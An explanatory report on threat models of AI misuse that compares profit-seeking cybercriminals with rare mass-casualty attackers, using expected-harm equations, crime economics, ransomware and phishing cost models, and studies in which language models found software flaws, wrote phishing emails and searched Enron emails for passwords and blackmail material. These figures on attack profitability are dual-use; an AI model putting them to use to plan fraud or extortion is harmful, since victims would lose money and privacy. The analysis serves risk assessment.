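# Profit-driven cybercriminals and ideologically driven mass-casualty attackers in AI threat models

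## The two kinds of attacker and how threat models count them

AI systems can help people find flaws in software, write convincing fraudulent messages and plan laboratory work. The companies that build these systems, and the governments that regulate them, try to estimate how much extra harm criminals and terrorists could do using them. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about whether making an attack cheaper or easier leads more people to attack or helps the same few people succeed more often. The effect may differ between criminals who attack for money and the very small number of people who want to kill on a large scale.

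A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, how they would do it, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage would result. Computer security specialists use the term more narrowly, for a description of the adversaries, attack routes and defences relevant to one target, such as a bank's payment system. Halstead and Righetti (2026) draw this contrast in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* and adopt the wider sense, which also includes an estimate of how large or likely the harm is.

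*Uplift* is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI, compared with the same attacker using other available tools. A chatbot that only recites a virology textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks. Some of the novices used a mid-2025 AI model, and the rest used the internet alone. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, so the uplift was close to zero for those novices using that model, which is now dated.

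### Who the attackers are

A profit-seeking attacker stops or changes target when an attack is no longer profitable. One of the main ways these attackers make money is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts the files on a victim's computers so that nobody can read them without a key the attacker holds. The attacker demands payment for the key and often also threatens to publish stolen copies of the files. Online fraudsters deceive people into sending money, which requires no break-in. They might pose as a supplier with a new bank account, or court a stranger for weeks before proposing a fake investment.

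*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that attacks on computers and internet-enabled fraud together cost the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of that. Businesses bear another $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on defence, so the criminals' income is well below the total. The estimate also includes some damage by spies and political hackers, because it defines cybercrime by method rather than motive. Other estimates differ; *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, cites an industry estimate that scammers alone stole more than $442 billion in 2024–25.

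Whatever the right total is, it comes from a great many small incidents. WannaCry, self-spreading malware from 2017, is among the costliest cyberattacks on record, and even the high estimates put its damage at about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti think $1 billion is more accurate.

A mass-casualty attacker wants to kill many people, usually for ideological or religious reasons. The weapons that worry AI developers most are biological and chemical. A biological weapon is a bacterium, a virus, or a toxin from a living thing, released to cause illness or death. Some of these agents spread from person to person, as influenza does, so a small release could grow into an epidemic. Anthrax almost never spreads this way, so it harms the people exposed to the release itself. A chemical weapon is a poisonous substance, and the number of people it harms depends on how much the attacker makes and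 how well it disperses.

In the best-known chemical case, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. They punctured plastic bags of the liquid with umbrella tips. Transformer reports that hundreds could have died if the attackers had turned the liquid into a fine mist, as they first planned. Biological attacks have killed fewer people. Abi Olvera, a writer who interviewed biosecurity professionals, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States.

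### The basic equation

Harm from a weekly trickle of frauds and harm from an epidemic that may never happen look hard to compare. Risk analysts put them on the same footing by estimating *expected* harm, the average over all the ways a year could go, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their cyber risk models from four factors:

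expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the general method, which is meant for biological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

In a hypothetical country, 20 ransomware gangs each attack 50 companies a year, which makes 1,000 attempts. Two percent of the attempts succeed, and each of those 20 attacks does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a year.

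The 20 gangs are the *actor pool*, the number of people or groups who could carry out a given kind of attack. The 50 attacks each gang attempts a year are the *attempt rate*. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 attacks a year, but only at a particular cost and expected payment. Economists would call the total number of attacks attempted at a given cost and expected return the *supply of attacks*.

Halstead and Righetti group potential computer criminals and other attackers by skill, and the more skilled groups are smaller. Drawing on a small survey of security experts and forecasters, they estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 organisations (including the well-known criminal groups), and a few dozen states. Most hobbyists may never attack anyone, so they estimate willingness separately from capability.

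Other modellers divide the equation differently, which matters when comparing their results. Murray and colleagues count the actors who would attempt an attack, so their first number already includes willingness. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses six factors, counting the people able to make a virus and then applying a "radicalization rate", the share of them who would try in a given year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine actors and attempts into a single annual volume of attacks and use the same three-part product for cyber and biological misuse. That is enough for adding up harm, but it doesn't show whether an increase comes from new attackers or from existing attackers making more attempts.

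### Three things AI can change

AI could lower the cost of each attempt, raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, or increase the number of people able to attack. In the table, each change raises one of the invented numbers by half.

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 50 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
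| Cheaper attempts | 20 | 75 | 2% | $1 million | $30 million |
| Better odds | 20 | 50 | 3% | $1 million | $30 million |
| More able gangs | 30 | 50 | 2% | $1 million | $30 million |
| All three | 30 | 75 | 3% | $1 million | $67.5 million |

Any one change adds $10 million, and all three together more than triple the harm because the factors multiply. The row for cheaper attempts also depends on the assumption that the gangs use their savings to attack 75 companies each. Cost is not in the equation, so lowering it raises expected harm only if attackers respond. Better odds raise expected harm even if attackers don't change their behavior, since the same 1,000 attempts produce 30 successes instead of 20.

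Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in their chance of success "efficacy uplift". They also describe "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims, which would mainly increase the damage per successful attack.

The factors can also change together. A gang that succeeds more often earns more per attempt, so it has a reason to make more attempts. If its chance of success doubles and it then doubles its attempts, harm quadruples. A modeller who holds the attempt rate fixed will predict that harm only doubles.

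*Elasticity* measures how strong such a response is, here as the percentage change in attempted attacks for a one per cent change in their cost. If the cost of an attempt falls by 10 per cent and the gangs make 1,200 attempts instead of 1,000, attempts have risen by 20 per cent and the elasticity is 2. (Strictly it is minus 2, because attempts go up as cost goes down, but economists often drop the sign.) If the gangs still make 1,000 attempts and keep the savings, the elasticity is zero.

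Cybercrime is already so large that even a modest response would add billions of dollars in damage. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 per cent increase in damage would add about $100 billion a year, a level at which some AI companies say further safeguards may be warranted. A 2 per cent increase would add $10 billion. They also warn that the data are too poor to show increases of this size directly, so a modeller cannot estimate the elasticity just by waiting for the totals.

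Elasticity is hard to define for mass-casualty attacks. It relies on percentage changes, which can't be calculated from a starting value of zero, and in most years there are no known attempts to cause an epidemic.

### A thesis and its rival

One thesis is that the two kinds of attacker sit at opposite ends of this scale. Cybercriminals want money, so when attacks get cheaper, some that were unprofitable become profitable, and somebody carries them out. Mass-casualty attacks are limited by how few people want mass death, and cheaper weapons do not increase that number.

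In cybersecurity, DFRLab's *AI in Cyber and Software Security* (2024) says that once AI supplies the means there will be "no shortage of actors with 'motives'", including defenders. On mass-casualty attacks, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", which Righetti treats as widely accepted. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people a year, and a wish to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers must be far rarer than a wish to kill one person.

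Even if the thesis is right and few people intend mass-casualty attacks, AI could still increase the number of attacks by making more people able to carry them out. Suppose that 10,000 people can build a biological weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. That averages one attempt a century. If AI raises the number of able people to 100,000, and the newcomers are just as likely to try, the average rises to one attempt a decade.

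The rival view is that some people would like to cause mass death but do not try because they expect to fail. Their *latent intent* leaves no trace in the record. Righetti reports that technical difficulty is the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism, and that it is also part of why so few have tried. In his example, a person who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance. On this view, the one-in-a-million rate is itself a result of difficulty. If AI made success look likely enough to raise the rate tenfold, and also made 100,000 people able to carry out an attack, there would be one attempt a year.

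The most prominent statement of the rival view is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In it, as quoted by Transformer, Amodei wrote that there may be "a large number" of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. Computer crime offers a partial precedent. Halstead and Righetti found that individual hackers regularly released worms, which are self-spreading programs, between 1998 and 2005. Better security then put such attacks beyond most individuals, and Halstead and Righetti expect many to return if AI lowers the barrier. However, vandalising computers is very different from wanting mass death, so the precedent shows only that people may be willing to attack even when no attacks occur.

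The two camps also disagree about how mass-casualty attackers think. The practitioners Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* think would-be killers weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that for nearly any purpose a bomb, a gun or a chemical weapon is better than a virus, which nobody can aim or time. If so, mass-casualty attackers do respond to a weapon's drawbacks, but by choosing another weapon, and AI makes some of those other weapons easier to use too. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), calls most individual bad actors disturbed and their behaviour "unpredictable and irrational". If he is right, predictions that assume they weigh benefits against drawbacks would be unreliable.

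The historical record offers little basis for choosing between the views. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that analysts have a huge sample of cyberattacks, successful and failed, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks. The United States also trains nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, and almost none of them has attacked anyone, but how strongly this suggests that intent is rare depends on how many of them could carry out an attack. Two experts whom Olvera consulted estimated how many people in American academia could misuse a viral genome, one at 6,000 to 10,000 and the other at 40 to 70. If one in a thousand capable people tried each year, the country would see an attempt about once in 20 years with 50 capable people, and ten attempts a year with 10,000, which is far more than the public record shows.

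## How a profit-seeking attacker decides whether to attack

Most economic work on crime starts from a model by Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how much a government should spend on police and courts and how heavily it should punish. The answer depends on how offenders respond. Becker assumed that they choose much as other people do, and commit a crime when they expect to end up better off than if they had spent the same time and money on something else. For someone who attacks computers or defrauds people online, the condition for attacking is:

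chance of success × takings > cost of the attack + chance of conviction × punishment + earnings forgone

The punishment is a sum of money, either a fine or whatever the attacker would pay to avoid prison.

Suppose a fraudster needs a week to pose as a company's supplier and has a 5 per cent chance of getting $100,000, so the expected takings are $5,000. Forged documents and stolen email access cost $1,000, a 1 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $150,000 adds $1,500, and the fraudster gives up the $1,000 an honest job would have paid that week. The total cost is $3,500, so the fraud is worth trying. If the honest job paid $3,000, the total cost would be $5,500 and the fraud would not be worth trying.

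The same expected punishment can come from many convictions with light sentences or a few with heavy ones. In a later lecture, Becker pointed out that a state can therefore spend less on catching criminals if it punishes those it convicts more severely. This works badly on people who enjoy risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a harsher sentence does. Online, the chance of conviction is often tiny, since many attackers live where their victims' police cannot reach them. In most cases, the attacker then decides by comparing the likely takings with the cost of the attack.

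Attackers can also reuse a technique, which changes the sum. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, considered a thief who knows of an unreported flaw in widely used software. Each theft might reveal the flaw to defenders, who would then fix it everywhere. If that happens with a probability of 5 per cent each time, the thief can expect about 20 thefts before the flaw stops working, so:

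value of the flaw = expected profit per theft ÷ chance that a theft reveals it

At $10,000 a theft, the flaw is worth $200,000. If defenders double their chance of spotting it, its value falls to $100,000, even if they never catch the thief. A thief who must spend $150,000 to find and exploit the flaw would go ahead in the first case but not in the second. Schechter and Smith restrict the model to thieves because they assume that thieves, unlike terrorists, will not stage an attack that they expect to lose them money.

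### Why most vulnerable people escape

Billions of people neglect basic security precautions, yet only a small fraction of them suffer harm in any year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average across everyone targeted, not only against the people it would work on. An attacker could get into some bank accounts just by knowing the name of the owner's dog. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth, so nobody does it, and those accounts stay safe even though their owners did nothing to protect them.

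Whether an attack is profitable on average depends heavily on how its cost grows with the number of targets. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. Spam is an example. The cost of a manual attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because someone has to research, write to or talk to each one.

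Mass attacks cost far less per target than attacks on individuals. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target would reach 386 people, if that time is valued at the US minimum wage.

In one experiment, phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords, succeeded 16 per cent of the time when they were generic and 72 per cent when they were personalised. But Herley calculates that an improvement of that size would have justified spending only about two thousandths of a cent more on each message in the spam campaign. Personalising messages for that little was impossible while people had to write them by hand.

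Hand-made attacks therefore make sense only against people or companies that have much more than the average amount to steal and that the attacker can identify. Wealth is concentrated enough for this to work. According to Herley, fewer than 2 per cent of people in the United States have more than the average wealth, so an attacker who looks for rich victims ignores nearly everyone.

Rich people are not necessarily easy to rob, though, and those who are can be hard to find. Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is a *viable* target, meaning one whom an attacker could rob at a profit. An attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, mammograms, after decades of refinement, come back positive only about 14.5 times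 as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it.

The same problem may explain why so many fraudulent emails tell implausible stories. Let *d* be the share of people who are viable targets, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of an attempt on someone who is not viable. Attacking everybody is profitable only if *d* × *G* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *C*. If 1 per cent of people are viable, *G* must be more than 99 times *C*.

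If attacking everybody doesn't pay, the attacker has to choose targets. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates how selective the attacker should be. In one example, the gain is nine times the cost, one person in ten is viable, and the attacker can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. The attacker then profits most by attacking about a quarter of the population, which catches 82 per cent of the viable targets. If only one person in 100 is viable and nothing else changes, the same formulas show that the most profitable plan catches only about 34 per cent of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

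An email scammer can send the first message at almost no cost, but every reply starts a long conversation that someone has to conduct by hand. A plausible story would draw replies from many people who would later become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on the best prospects.

This means many people and small businesses are safe because attacking them would cost more than it earned, and they would lose that protection if the cost fell far enough.

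### Getting paid, and renting the tools

Breaking into a computer does not by itself produce money. A thief with a stolen bank password can order a transfer, but the bank can usually reverse it once someone notices. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of theft, which would explain reports that stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Access to infected home computers was also cheap in the early 2010s, at $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries.

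Ransomware attackers largely avoid the need to find a buyer for stolen data, because the victim pays them. A hospital's patient records may be worthless to a thief, but the hospital needs them back, and it can pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, date ransomware's rise to prominence to CryptoLocker, a 2013 attack that collected payment in Bitcoin. They cite FBI figures of about $24 million in damage for 2015 and $209 million for the first three months of 2016. The two figures may not count the same things, but such a large increase suggests that easier payment led to many more attacks.

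Ransomware gangs now divide up the work, an arrangement called *ransomware-as-a-service*. A core group writes the malicious software and runs the websites where victims negotiate and pay. Other criminals, called affiliates, break into companies and install the software, often by buying access from specialists who have already broken into the network. When a victim pays, the core group and the affiliate split the ransom.

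Sharing software among affiliates lowers the cost of entry. If the software and websites cost $200,000 to build, a gang that works alone and attacks ten companies has to recover $20,000 from each attack before it makes a profit. If 20 affiliates share the software and each attacks ten companies, the figure falls to $1,000. An affiliate who pays only a share of each ransom needs no money for software in advance. But the arrangement makes the smallest victims less attractive, because if the core group keeps 20 per cent, an affiliate needs a ransom 25 per cent larger to cover the cost of the same break-in.

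Criminals can also rent the tools for breaking in. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian-language market for *exploits*, which are programs or techniques that use a particular software flaw. Exploits there cost between $150 and $8,000. Some sellers rented out kits by the week or month, and Allodi found that renting cut the cost of an attack drastically. The market's administrators checked newcomers' standing on other hacking forums, so even a buyer with money needed a reputation to get in. Allodi took about six months to build a credible enough identity.

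### When ransomware stops paying

Laszka and colleagues built what they believe was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware, a model in which the attacker and the victims each choose their best response to the other. Organisations decide how often to back up their files, and the attacker decides how much effort to put in and what ransom to demand. More effort infects more organisations, but with diminishing returns. A victim pays if the ransom is no higher than the value of the files it would otherwise lose, so an organisation with recent backups will pay only a small ransom.

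attacker's profit = paying victims × ransom − unit cost × effort − cost of developing the ransomware

The numerical illustration assumes 100 identical organisations and measures costs in arbitrary units. If the attacker's unit cost of effort is above 15, the attacker gives up because the ransoms would not cover the expense. Between 10 and 15, the attacker gives up only if the organisations coordinate and all make more backups than each would choose alone. Without coordination they make too few, because each ignores how its own backups affect whether ransomware is worthwhile at all. Below 10, deterrence is not realistic.

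The formulas also show that attacks can start suddenly. When there is no ransomware, organisations still keep some backups in case a disk fails, and with that level of backup a victim would pay about 2.4 units. If the unit cost is just under 15, the attacker's best plan is to infect about a fifth of the organisations, which barely covers the effort and the development cost of 10. If the unit cost is slightly higher, no plan breaks even. A small fall in cost can therefore take the attacker from no attacks to infecting a fifth of the organisations, at least until organisations respond with better backups.

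This jump comes from the development cost, which the attacker has to recover however few organisations it infects. An affiliate who rents the software has roughly no development cost, and with that cost set to zero in the formulas, attacks stop at about 24 instead of 15. In this model, sharing ransomware keeps attacks profitable at costs that would make a lone gang quit.

Laszka and colleagues also split the organisations into two groups, such as hospitals and universities. When losing data becomes more costly for one group, the attacker can demand more from it and shifts effort towards it, so the other group suffers less. Because of this *substitution*, attacks on one kind of victim can fall without a fall in attacks overall. The model has only one attacker, so it leaves out competition between gangs and the arrival of new ones.

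### Attackers who avoid work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers who target the general public do best by reusing an exploit and replacing it only when it earns too little. Building a reliable exploit takes a lot of skilled work, but reusing it takes almost none, and its takings decline slowly as people update their software. This contradicts the assumption, common in security advice, that attackers will sooner or later use every flaw they can. Earlier research had found that attackers at scale used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

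Allodi and colleagues tested the idea on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether both used the same flaw. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent of pairs did. Attackers also rarely used a second flaw in the same version of a program, because it would have given them access to few additional computers.

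In one clear exception, attackers exploited two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 that became public 98 days apart. The researchers compared the published code for the two exploits and found that one was essentially a rearrangement of the other with different variable names, so the second had cost almost nothing to make. One case is thin evidence, but it is what the theory predicts when the cost of a new exploit falls close to zero, and AI may also reduce that cost.

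The data come from one company's customers, are more than a decade old, and do not identify the attackers. The slow turnover could also mean that only a few people were able to write exploits and had no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely because many sellers were competing in the underground markets. The two explanations matter for AI because they predict different effects on the supply of exploits. If attackers were avoiding the expense of new exploits, reducing that expense would lead to more exploits only once the old ones stopped making money or the new ones cost very little. If skilled people were scarce, a tool that replaced their skill could increase the supply immediately.

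### How many more targets become worth attacking

A simple model shows roughly how the supply of attacks responds to cost. Let *C* now be the full cost of an attack, including the expected punishment and forgone earnings, let *p* be the chance of success, and let a target's value be what the attacker would collect from a successful attack. A target is worth attacking if *p* times its value is greater than *C*, which means its value must be greater than *C*/*p*. A target whose value is exactly *C*/*p* is the *marginal target*, because the expected payment just covers the cost.

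The next step is to count the targets above that line. Wealth and company size tend to follow a *power law*, in which there are a few very large values and a great many small ones. The number of targets worth more than some amount *v* is then

number of targets worth more than *v* = *K* / *v*^α

where *K* is a constant that sets the overall number of targets, and the exponent α describes how quickly they become rarer as their value rises. Putting *C*/*p* in place of *v* gives

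number worth attacking = *K* × (*p*/*C*)^α

If α is 1.5, halving the cost multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The added targets are all less valuable than the ones already worth attacking, so the total value within reach grows more slowly. When α is greater than 1, that total is proportional to (*p*/*C*)^(α − 1), so here it rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

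In the table, an attack at first costs $10,000 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so the attacker breaks even on a target worth $200,000, and 1,000 targets are worth more than that.

| | Cost | Chance of success | Break-even value | Targets worth attacking | Their total value | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10,000 | 5% | $200,000 | 1,000 | $600 million | $30 million |
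| Half the cost | $5,000 | 5% | $100,000 | 2,830 | $849 million | $42 million |
| Twice the chance | $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | 2,830 | $849 million | $85 million |

When the cost of an attack halves, the number of attacks nearly triples, but the criminals' takings rise by only about 40 per cent, because the average target is now worth $300,000 instead of $600,000. Counting incidents would therefore exaggerate the growth in the money stolen. Doubling the chance of success makes the same targets worth attacking as halving the cost does, but it also doubles the takings from all of them, including the large ones that were already worth attacking. In this model, an AI tool that doubles the chance of success therefore gives criminals about twice the takings of one that halves the cost.

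The elasticity of attacks with respect to cost is α. The value of 1.5 is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If α were 1.2, halving the cost would multiply attacks by 2.3 and the value within reach by 1.15. If α were 2, it would multiply them by 4 and 2.

The calculation also assumes that somebody attacks every target worth attacking. Attackers who face an entry cost will not start until they expect to recover it, so the response may come in jumps, as in the ransomware game.

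Criminal labour is limited too. If 20 gangs can each manage 50 attacks a year, they can hit 1,000 targets, and having more worthwhile targets does not by itself raise that limit. If attacks become cheaper because each takes half as many hours, the same gangs could carry out 2,000, still well short of 2,830. They would need new recruits to reach the rest. Even then, other shortages, such as too few people to negotiate ransoms or launder money, could limit the number of attacks.

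*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who can make repeated attempts on one system and a defender who reacts, knowing how the attacker decides. The attacker gives up altogether if each attempt's chance of success is at or below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the gain from getting in. If an attempt costs $5,000 and success brings in $100,000, the threshold is about 4.9 per cent. If the cost falls to $2,500, the defender has to reduce the chance of success to about 2.5 per cent to make the attacker give up.

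A defender who can do that will cancel out the effect of cheaper attacks. Otherwise, the defender will see more attempts. With the original costs, the attacker's best number of attempts peaks at about seven, when each has a 13 per cent chance of success. Fewer attempts are enough on a weaker system, so the weakest systems do not attract the most attempts.

### What happened when police raised the cost

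Some of the best evidence on how attackers respond comes from *booter* services. These websites charge a few tens of dollars a month to launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a chosen website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Anyone can buy an attack, and police in several countries have tried different ways to shut the trade down.

Collier and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared the effects of police actions using five years of attack measurements and the usage figures that booters publish. They used a regression model for event counts to test whether attacks fell after each action, and found that several actions had a statistically significant effect. Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, and sentencing offenders had no widespread effect, since attackers in one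 country ignored sentences in another. After the FBI seized the websites of several booters at the end of 2018, the market stayed depressed for months.

Police began a larger international operation in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. But the replacements had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, and denial-of-service attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. The operators could evidently reopen with little effort, but customers either could not find the new addresses or no longer trusted them.

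These results show that attacks respond to obstacles, but we can't calculate an elasticity from them because nobody knows what price rise the takedowns were equivalent to. A fall of 20 to 40 per cent implies an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4 if losing a familiar booter deterred customers as much as a doubling of the price, but 2 to 4 if it deterred them only as much as a 10 per cent rise. Many of the customers were young people retaliating over online games, who may give up more easily than a ransomware affiliate with an income to protect.

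Prices in the exploit market are closer to the cost that the theory is about. Allodi matched the exploits on sale there with Symantec's records of attacks and found that criminals were less likely to use the more expensive ones at scale, as one would expect if cost limits the number of attacks. But the comparison is between different exploits, and some sellers may have charged more for exploits that suited a few careful buyers and would not have been widely used at any price.

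## What AI changes in the costs and takings of ransomware and fraud

A small ransomware gang's largest expense is usually its members' time. Murray and colleagues estimated what such a gang could do without AI, as the baseline for one of their risk models. The gang they describe has about ten members, rents its ransomware as an affiliate and attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. Half of its attempts fail after about a day's work. The rest take five or ten days, so an attempt takes a little over four days on average. Their best guess is that the gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

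Each attempt has to succeed at five steps. The gang has a 60 per cent chance of getting into the network, then a 50 per cent chance of running its software there. It has a 70 per cent chance of gaining administrator access, a 65 per cent chance of spreading to other machines and an 80 per cent chance of doing enough damage to threaten the victim. The chance of completing all five is about 11 per cent. About 30 per cent of the victims threatened this way then pay, so roughly 3 attempts in 100 earn anything.

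Suppose each member costs $30,000 a year, Murray and colleagues' rough figure for a Russian specialist, and tools and servers cost $5,000 a month. The gang then spends $360,000 a year, or $1,800 per attempt. Six victims pay an average of $100,000 each, and the group that supplies the ransomware keeps 20 per cent of the ransoms.

| | Attempts a year | Cost per attempt | Victims who pay | Gang's income | Yearly profit | Smallest ransom worth seeking |
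|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | $1,800 | 6 | $480,000 | $120,000 | $75,000 |
| Half the work per attempt | 400 | $900 | 12 | $960,000 | $600,000 | $37,500 |
| Twice the chance of payment | 200 | $1,800 | 12 | $960,000 | $600,000 | $37,500 |
| Both | 400 | $900 | 24 | $1,920,000 | $1,560,000 | $18,750 |

Halving the work or doubling the chance of payment multiplies the profit by five, because the gang's income doubles while its costs stay the same. The two changes are equally valuable here because the gang runs out of working hours long before it runs out of companies to attack. Either change also makes smaller companies worth attacking. The table assumes that AI costs nothing and that victims do not improve their defences. How far down the table a real gang could move depends on which parts of the work AI can do.

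### Choosing victims and getting in

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will change which attacks are profitable. They start from a simple equation, adapted from the ransomware model by Laszka and colleagues:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it

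The attacker pays for an exploit once, however many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but less than a thousand times easier. If an attacker makes 20 cents per user, the small program brings in $2,000 and the large one $2 million. If the exploits cost $5,000 and $500,000, only the large program is worth attacking. An AI system that cut the cost of the smaller exploit to $500 would make the small program worth attacking too.

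To see how close this was, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. The researchers judged this too expensive to be profitable, since companies with millions of users pay an average of only about $500 for a report of this type of flaw.

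The $90 does not include the researchers' time checking the reports. At half an hour per report, checking would have taken 27 hours, or nine hours for each serious flaw, so most of the cost would still have been human labour. Carlini and colleagues expect models to take over the checking too, and models have become much better at this kind of work since the test.

Flaws in little-used software may also last longer. The researchers wrote to the extensions' developers, and only one replied and fixed the problem. In Schechter and Smith's formula, a flaw is worth more when a theft is less likely to lead to its repair, so an attacker might earn more from an obscure program than you would expect from its number of users.

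Many attacks begin with a deceptive email instead of a software flaw, and AI has made these emails very cheap to personalise. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one from a target's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. At that rate, an attacker could generate between 700,000 and 1.4 million emails for $2,800, the sum that paid for 386 hours of human attention in Herley's example. The study also reports a success rate of 94.3 per cent for GPT-4, but this is based on 105 messages written about three people, so it is weak evidence of how many recipients would be deceived.

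A 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to 101 people, is a better guide to that. Of the people who received generic emails, 12 per cent clicked a link. The share was 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, the same as for emails by human experts. The AI emails were therefore four and a half times as effective as generic ones, the same advantage that personalised emails had in the older experiment that Herley used.

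Even so, personalising every message would not be profitable for every spammer. It costs $2,000 to $4,000 per million emails. If takings rise in line with clicks, personalising adds three and a half times what generic emails earn, so it pays only if generic emails already earn at least roughly $600 to $1,100 per million. Herley's spam campaign earned $8 per million. A fraudster who impersonates suppliers can take tens of thousands of dollars from one company, which would more than cover the cost of personalising a million emails.

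AI can also help attackers choose victims. For the gang in Murray and colleagues' model, one slow step is reading about each vulnerable company to judge whether it could pay a large ransom. A language model can do that reading cheaply. But even with a language model, an attacker running a mass email campaign has to obtain accounts and servers that spam filters don't block, and replace any that the filters later block.

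### Finding what is valuable

Ransomware gangs usually treat every victim alike because studying each one would take too long. Encrypting files works on most people because nearly everyone wants their files back. But it earns little from people who have backups or keep their files online, and those people may have secrets they would pay much more to protect. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between a crude attack on many people and a careful attack on a few. A model that can examine a victim's messages and photographs could make a careful attack on everyone practical.

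They tested this mainly on archives that were already public, including emails and phone recordings from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

| Material | What the model looked for | Cost of the search | What it found | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 Enron emails | Passwords | $60–100 | More than 600 | 10–17 cents |
| 680 Enron recordings | Incriminating conversations | Up to $15 | 3 | About $5 |
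| 1 million images from the web | Private financial documents | About $10,000 | 12 | About $830 |
| The same Enron emails, sorted by employee | Secrets useful for blackmail | Several thousand dollars | 1 extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |

A conventional tool for finding passwords cost only $1.50. It found about 300, but nearly a third of its results were false alarms, compared with fewer than one in 20 for the language model. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model was worth its extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The conventional tool found only 21 passwords when the researchers translated the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the language model's results varied by no more than 6 per cent. AI may therefore matter most to criminals whose victims speak languages that existing tools handle badly.

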